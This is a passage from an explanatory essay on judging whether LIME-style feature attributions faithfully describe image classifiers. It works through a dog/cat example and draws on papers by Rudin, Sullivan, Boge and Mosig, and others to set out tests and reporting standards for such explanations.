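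Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results still hold when any finite number of inputs are explained, provided that any anchors don't overlap. They also cite related results, including one by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that feature attributions often fail as tests of a model's properties in general settings. None of the new theorems assumes an attempt to deceive, although someone can also deliberately build a model that perturbation-based explanations misdescribe.

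The main limit of the negative results is that they concern certainty. A trained network is unlikely to behave like g, and a user may reasonably think that some functions are far more probable than others. Günther and colleagues leave for future research explanations that change these probabilities. They accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where a wrong lead does little harm. If a developer suspects from a LIME explanation that a wolf detector relies on snow, they can test this on photographs of wolves without snow.

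The positive results are limited too, because an informative explanation may rule out very little. Günther and colleagues suggest giving users additional information with the explanation, such as a distance within which the gradient is known to change slowly. They prove that this makes gradient explanations informative for functions with bounded gradients. But that distance has to come from knowledge of the model, since testing a finite number of inputs can't rule out a sudden change between them.

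## Does a failed test refute the explanation?

In the three-class dog example, the classifier labelled the whole photograph "dog", the highlighted region A "cat" and the rest of the photograph "other". A critic of LIME could argue from this result as follows:

1. A faithful explanation names what the prediction depended on.
2. If the prediction depended on those parts, they alone should reproduce it.
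3. They do not.
4. So the explanation is unfaithful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to defend LIME here has to reject at least one of them.

### Where the argument breaks

In the first premise, "what the prediction depended on" can mean everything it depended on or only some of it. If it means everything, the second premise is close to true by definition, because the parts left out made no difference. But the first premise is then false, because LIME displays at most five superpixels, however many the prediction depended on. If it means only some, LIME can satisfy the first premise, but the second is false, because some of the causes of a prediction may not be enough to produce it. The argument is convincing only if the phrase changes meaning between the two premises.

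Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish completeness from faithfulness. They call an explanation complete if it covers enough of the model's behaviour, evidence or reasoning for its intended use. In their example, a map correctly highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, but doesn't help diagnose it or decide what to do next. In these terms, the picture of region A is incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being unfaithful.

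The claim that the parts alone should reproduce the prediction also fails when a part has its effect only in combination with others. If a classifier needs both A and B to predict a class, A alone won't reproduce the prediction, even though A contributed to it. The claim also fails when the missing parts were lowering a rival class's score. In the dog photograph, B kept the cat score low, so hiding B let "cat" overtake "dog" even though A still supported "dog".

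The fill used for masking can also change the label. This casts doubt on the third premise too, since the experiment only shows what the region and the fill produce together. The result depends, too, on whether the test requires the same label or similar confidence, because a region can keep the label but lose most of the confidence, as the wash-basin region did.

A critic can also argue that if the prediction depended on the region, the inverse, which hides that region, should get a different label. This argument fails when another part of the image can produce the same label, as in the goldfinch photograph, where three separate regions are each sufficient. In the dog photograph, hiding A changed the label to "other", which supports the explanation because it shows that A was necessary for the "dog" label.

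The failed test does refute a narrower claim, that region A is enough for the model to predict "dog" when the rest of the image is hidden in that particular way. People still disagree about whether someone who shows a LIME picture implicitly makes that claim.

### The critic's reply

The critic can answer that most users never see the coefficients. They see a photograph with a few bright patches and a class name, and take the patches to be the reason for the prediction. If the patches don't support that reading, the display misleads users even when every coefficient is right.

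Some evidence suggests that people read too much into LIME explanations. In the study that compared LIME with Anchors, students who had seen one LIME explanation chose to answer most questions about new cases but got about a third of those answers wrong. The cases were census records, so the study doesn't show how people read highlighted photographs.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in the same photograph. The two maps look almost identical. Rudin objects that researchers usually show only the map for the correct class, which gives readers confidence they would lose if they saw the other map. Region A has the same problem, because LIME highlights it for both "cat" and "dog".

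The reply is a valid objection to the picture but not to the coefficients, because a developer who reads the full list and knows that the numbers are averages has not been misled. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That would help, although a new name would not tell the user that B determines whether the model predicts dog or cat.

### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

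Rudin also argues more generally that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the model any more. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read directly.

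This argument shows that a surrogate will usually miss some of the classifier's scores. The dog surrogate misses all four scores by 0.0125 each. But the statement "A raises the dog score by 0.375 on average" is exactly true of that classifier, so a simple description of a complicated model can be true. Rudin's recommendation would work for the dog example, where a four-row table describes the whole classifier and shows that A alone gets "cat", but it is harder to follow for large networks. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible but accept that explanations after the fact are often the only option for many modern models.

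A surrogate can also match a model's predictions closely while using different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race. LIME's image version is less prone to this problem because it switches superpixels on and off independently.

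Philosophers call this kind of criticism the rationalization objection. A linear surrogate computes something different from the network and matches its outputs imperfectly. According to the objection, it therefore gives people a plausible story instead of the real reasons, and they think they understand the network when they don't.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses an answer from the philosopher Will Fleisher, who compares methods such as LIME to idealized models in science. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that the particles of a gas do not interact. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so ignoring them makes it easier to see what does matter. In Fleisher's view, LIME similarly simplifies the classifier, flags the features that make a difference, and concentrates on one causal pattern.

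The comparison suits LIME because a linear surrogate treats the parts of an image as if they did not interact. That assumption is nearly true for the dog score, so the surrogate is a good idealization there, but it is badly wrong for a classifier that needs both A and B, much as the gas law is at high pressure. Fleisher's answer therefore refutes the objection that a surrogate can never give understanding, but it doesn't settle whether a particular surrogate does.

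### When an idealization deceives

Sullivan's paper is about how to tell the difference. Her example of a failed idealization is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of road pollution to five kilometres but let farm pollution travel much further, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The theory of idealization that Sullivan applies to LIME allows a model to distort only what makes no difference to the result.

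She proposes several rules for checking this. Write f for the classifier, g for the surrogate and N for all the parts of an input. Two of the rules are then

map: g(x) = f(x) for every input x

elimination: label(N∖Y) = label(N) for every set Y of parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant

A looser version of either rule requires it to hold only with a probability above some threshold.

Showing the highlighted region alone tests one case of the elimination rule, where Y contains everything outside the region. The dog photograph fails this test because hiding B changes the label to "cat". By this rule, a picture that greys out B as irrelevant is a failed idealization. The surrogate, however, gives B a coefficient of 0.275, so it doesn't imply that B is irrelevant. The full rule is stricter, because hiding only some of the other parts must also leave the label unchanged. The ladybug region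 would fail the full rule, because enlarging the region slightly changed the label.

Sullivan judges that LIME and SHAP are at risk of failing because they agree imperfectly with the models they explain and are easy to manipulate. She writes that she knows of no experiment that captures elimination, but Shah and Sheppard's 2020 experiment with cats and dogs had come close. Their results are more direct evidence of failure than the studies Sullivan cites, though only for one network, one fill and the largest possible Y.

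Sullivan would want more than a method that passes such a rule, and also asks how the idealization is presented to users. Physicists know where the gas law stops working, but many people who see explanations of AI systems don't know where the simplifications are. This is a stronger form of the critic's reply, because a method must also get the presentation right.

One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of bonds. For the dog photograph, a search for a sufficient set would return both A and B, which would correct the impression that LIME's picture gives. She warns that this approach needs a rule for combining conflicting explanations, and that multiple explanations can confuse people.

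### Ruling out a rival account

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that explanations built on these methods should yield predictions that could turn out wrong. They are mostly interested in using AI models to learn about the world, as in medicine, but their standard also suits a single LIME explanation. They adopt a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a new result E:

power(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

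All the probabilities take the existing evidence into account. The measure runs from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. To rule out a rival hypothesis, a researcher needs a result that H predicts and the rival predicts will not happen. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving on water, vital forces could have explained the motion. He ruled out that explanation when he saw lifeless particles move in the same way.

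Suppose a user tests the dog photograph with black fill and the label changes to "cat". A may lack the evidence to separate dog from cat, or the black fill may have caused the change. Both hypotheses explain the result, so the user repeats the test with a generated background. Suppose the hypotheses start out equally likely, and the chance of seeing "cat" again is 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. If the label is "cat" again, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its explanatory power is 0.8.

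The test is weaker if the rival hypothesis is that the mask's outline caused the change, because a new fill may leave the same outline. If the chance of "cat" under this rival is 0.5, the same result raises the probability of the first hypothesis only to 0.64. A user can't tell how strongly a repeated failure supports the first hypothesis without specifying the rival.

By Boge and Mosig's standard, the labels "dog", "cat" and "other" don't refute an explanation until someone has stated what the explanation predicted. The dog surrogate correctly predicts the low dog score for A alone, and subtracting the cat surrogate from it correctly predicts that "cat" will score higher than "dog". These successes count for little here because the fit already included A alone, but the same test would be meaningful with 72 superpixels.

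Boge and Mosig describe how Schuhmacher and colleagues tested a network that detects tumours in tissue images. The network's activation map suggested that it had located the cancerous areas, but the network might have been responding to bright pixels. The researchers compared the map with a standard stain that made the tumour visible, and the two were consistent. The stain shows that the highlighted areas contained tumour, but it can't rule out that the network responded to something else that accompanies tumours.

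### Consistency with itself before agreement with others

A user who distrusts one method might run another and see whether they agree. Schuster and Boge argue that this agreement counts only if each method is first consistent with itself. Let z₁ and z₂ be two inputs together with their predictions, and let X(z) be the method's explanation of z. They require that

if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

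if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

where d′ and d measure how different the cases and the explanations are, and the thresholds depend on the context. In words, similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones. Otherwise, two methods may agree by accident or because they share a fault. LIME and KernelSHAP could agree, for instance, because both used black fill and the network responded to it.

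To apply these conditions to the dog photograph, the user would have to run LIME again on the region and on the inverse. The classifier gives these images different labels from the original, so LIME should explain them differently.

The requirement that different predictions have different explanations can be too strict. Schuster and Boge count Rudin's similar maps for "husky" and "flute" as a violation, but LIME correctly highlights region A for both "dog" and "cat", because A raises both scores. They also offer a weaker version that allows such overlaps if they are rare, and this is the appropriate version for LIME.

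They extend the conditions to whole models, so that similar models should get similar explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) found across 24 data sets that models with the same predictive behaviour could have substantially different explanations. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between tree-based and linear models. LIME uses a model's outputs on altered inputs, where two models can disagree even if they agree on ordinary data. A difference between their LIME explanations therefore counts against LIME only if the models also behave alike on the altered inputs.

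### An explanation that researchers tried to falsify

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) require claims about how a model works to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They repeat an earlier criticism that heatmaps often help researchers form intuitions without committing them to anything testable. They describe an imaginary translation model with a neuron that responds to doctors. If every doctor in the training data is male, the neuron might represent "doctor" or "male", and only new sentences that separate the two can show which. A highlighted patch of snow is ambiguous in the same way, because the classifier may respond to snow or to any bright background.

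Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) carried out such a test in *From Explainable to Explained AI*. They regard a heatmap as a measurement, and define an explanation as a description in words that predicts the model's output. They tested a published model that scores the risk of colorectal cancer from microscope images of tissue. They drew on its developers' statistical analyses to write the explanation that aggressive tumour tissue and tumour growing into fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and infiltrating immune cells lower it.

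They then looked for counterexamples by moving a small window across a slide so that it gradually took in each feature. Healthy glands should have lowered the risk score, but the score rose as they came into view, and glands elsewhere often scored very high. Immune cells also raised the score in one place, though many other areas with immune cells scored low. The claim about fat held up, as the score rose from 6 to 11 when the window took in more fat cells mixed with tumour. The researchers describe this result as highly consistent.

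Every window contains real tissue, so this test avoids the problem of fill. But moving the window also removes a strip of tissue on the other side, which could affect the score. The researchers also chose the places to test, so the results show that counterexamples exist but not how common they are.

To measure how well an explanation predicts the model's scores, they had GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, describe 132 patches of tissue. GPT-4o then used each description and a given explanation to predict whether the patch would get a high or low score. The table shows the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

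| Explanation | All 132 patches | The 29 most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The full explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Across all the patches, the full explanation predicted no better than the one-line version. Both include the claim that immune cells lower the score, which the sliding window had contradicted in one place. So a counterexample can show that a claim doesn't always hold, even though the claim is still useful on average, and a LIME coefficient is a claim about an average. GPT-4o's mistakes in reading tissue probably also lowered both explanations' scores.

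The same approach would work for the dog photograph. A user could write down "region A is enough for 'dog'" and then crop the photograph in several ways that keep A but include different amounts of B.

### What a LIME explanation should report

When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and about 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The survey is small and may have attracted people who like these methods. The difficulty of checking explanations comes partly from the methods themselves. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that LIME users have to choose a neighbourhood without being told what aspect of the explanation that choice controls.

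Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and that its results are meaningful only relative to them. They propose that studies report the assumptions along with the heatmap. The table below lists items that would let someone else test a LIME explanation of an image. The last column fills them in for the dog photograph, supposing that the hidden parts were grey.

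| Item | What to state | Dog photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Class | the class explained and its score on the whole input | dog, 0.70 |
| Contrast | the main rival and the coefficients for the difference | dog over cat: A 0.05, B 0.40 |
| Segmentation | how the image was divided, and how many parts are highlighted | two parts, one highlighted |
| Fill | what replaced hidden parts in the fit and in the tests, and the label of an empty image | grey in both; "other" |
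| Fit | the samples and their weights, R², and the errors on the whole input, the region and the inverse | all four combinations, equal weights; 0.997; 0.0125 on each |
| Region alone | the scores of the leading classes, and the surrogate's value | cat 0.55, dog 0.40; surrogate 0.41 for dog |
| Inverse | the same | other 0.60, dog 0.30; surrogate 0.31 for dog |

For a real photograph, R² should come from fresh samples, and the results should cover every fill that the user tried.

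The report should also state the claim in words, preferably before anyone runs the tests. For the dog photograph, the claim could be: "With grey fill, region A raises the dog score by 0.375 on average. A is necessary but not sufficient for the label 'dog'." The claim would be false if, under the same fill, the model still predicted "dog" from A alone or from the image without A.
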